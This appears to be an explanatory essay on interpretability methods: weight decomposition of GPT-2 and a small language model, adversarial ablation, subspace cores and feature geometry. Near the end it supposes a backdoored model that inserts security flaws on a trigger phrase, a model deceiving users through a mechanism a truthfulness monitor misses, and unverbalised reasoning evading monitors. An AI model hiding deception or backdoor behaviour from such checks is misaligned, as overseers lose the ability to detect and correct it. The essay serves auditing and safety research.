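Understanding how a model computes requires studying its weights as well as its activations. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied a singular value decomposition to the weight matrices of every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 Small. This splits each matrix into rank-1 parts that each read along one direction and write along another. They gave every part a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the part works normally, and at 0 it receives its input from a run on an altered prompt. They then trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to normal with as few parts as possible.

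| Task | Parts kept | KL divergence from the full model | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Completing a range of years | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% |

A single attention head seems able to do several jobs. In a head that helps copy names, one part separates names from actions, another highlights names, and a third picks out the first token of the text.

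For the first task, Schiffman's core in the same model had only six dimensions across two sites. GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 of these rank-1 parts, so 8.7% of them is still around 3,200. The two results are compatible because the core contains what passes through two points in the network, while the masks cover parts in all 12 layers. A computation with thousands of parts can therefore produce a small subspace.

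The original obstacle also applies to this method, because Ahmad and colleagues had to choose the three tasks. In addition, a matrix can't have more parts than its rank, and the parts' read directions must be perpendicular to one another, as must their write directions. So if the weights act on features in superposition, singular directions can't give each feature its own part.

### Decomposing a whole language model

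Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, removed both restrictions. In work published by the interpretability company Goodfire, they decomposed all the attention and MLP weights of a language model at once, without choosing a task. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a rank-1 part that reads along v and writes along u, and Δ is a small remainder. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, and a matrix can have more parts than rows or columns. Training looks for parts that matter on as few tokens as possible:

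1. A second network estimates the importance g of each part for each token, from 0 to 1.
2. Each part is multiplied by a number between g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays as it is, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full.
3. Some of these numbers are random. Others come from an adversarial search for the combination that changes the model's predictions most.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the importance estimates to keep the predictions close to normal in both cases. It also penalises high importance, with an extra penalty for parts that are important on many tokens.

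The adversarial search matters because two parts can cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the output by 5. A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together would not detect that either part affects the output.

The model had four layers and 67 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. The method found about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. Allowing up to four times as many parts did not increase the number used, so the method doesn't seem to split features as SAEs do.

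This description still misses much of the model's behaviour. When the team kept only the parts rated as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8–12% of its training. The adversarial search also did more damage the longer it ran, with the KL divergence from the intact model rising from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160, so parts rated as unimportant can still matter in combination. Braun and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, and it's unclear how much would be enough.

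### Six parts or 150?

Braun and colleagues' clearest example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 59%. The team looked for the parts behind this prediction first by keeping as few parts as possible, then by also requiring the prediction to hold under the adversarial search.

| Parts kept | Other parts removed | Other parts set adversarially |
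|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | under 0.05% |
| 150 | 100% | 44% |

The six parts form two paths that are easy to understand. One carries the princess's gender to the next token. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes an object pronoun more likely. With only these parts, the model gives its prediction a higher probability than normal, and it also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". By the standard of a retention test, the six parts explain the prediction.

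But the adversarial result shows that the six parts don't control the prediction by themselves. According to Braun and colleagues, these parts fail to suppress paths that lead to other words. Schiffman's verb-agreement axis likewise did better alone than the intact model. Because a retention test fixes everything outside the subspace, it can't show how the network handles competing signals.

The adversarial test may be too strict, since it can combine the parts in ways that no real input would. Fewer than 150 parts may therefore be involved. Still, the team did not try to explain all 150, which cover one word of one sentence in a very small model.

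### What should an explanation describe?

Schiffman argues that researchers should look for what recurs across models instead of cataloguing the parts of one. Training selects a network for its behaviour, and many arrangements of weights can produce it, so a detailed description of one network may mostly describe accidents of its training. He compares this to writing an operation as a matrix. The same operation might swap two coordinates in one coordinate system, and in another leave one coordinate alone and flip the sign of the other. The matrix entries differ, but the eigenvalues are 1 and −1 in both. Schiffman sees circuits and sparse features as similar to the entries, and cores as closer to the eigenvalues. The transfer of cores between model families supports his view.

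However, an auditor may need to find something that models do not share. Suppose one model out of ten inserts a security flaw into code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. A search for what all ten have in common would discard this behaviour. A feature dictionary might include the trigger even if nobody suspected it, which is a strong reason to keep building such dictionaries. But the dictionary has no examples to learn from if the phrase never occurs in its training text. Work on SAEs continues, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new variant called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders.

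A third view is that meaning lies in curved shapes inside the subspaces. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE represents this curve with 23 features, and none of their descriptions mentions rhyme. The descriptions include words beginning with "Hor", labels for the parties in a court case, and the sides of triangles.

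The shape also matters for interventions. Goodfire trained a small model to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley, and found that the activations for the car's different positions lie along a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the images or made the car jump. The circle of months shows why. If January is at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0), the point halfway between them is (0, 0), which is equally far from every month and represents none of them.

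This view refines the subspace account more than it contradicts it. The circle lies in a plane, and a retention test can find that plane. But to interpret the plane, we also need to know which of its points the model uses and how they are arranged.

### What subspaces can do now

Subspaces are already useful when researchers know what they are looking for. Researchers can use them to steer a model, as when SASA's weekday group raised the probability of a weekday name from 5% to 80%. They can also monitor a known variable once they have found a reliable direction for it. Reading that direction takes one dot product per token, though they would need to check it again after further training. Subspaces could also help compare two versions of a model that do the same task equally well, since the coordinates inside their cores could show whether both versions still distinguish the same situations.

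None of these uses requires an account of the whole model, and subspaces can't yet provide one. Even if a subspace passes both retention and ablation tests, prompts outside the test set may activate a different mechanism outside the subspace. For instance, a model might usually represent whether its statements are true along one direction, but sometimes deceive users through a mechanism that doesn't involve that direction, so a monitor on it would miss the deception. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that nothing outside the subspace matters on any input, and no current method comes close.

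Leading teams have meanwhile moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

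One reason for the change is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so relying on a model's written reasoning is riskier. Monitors could also read subspaces inside the model, but this would help only with kinds of misalignment that researchers already know how to look for.
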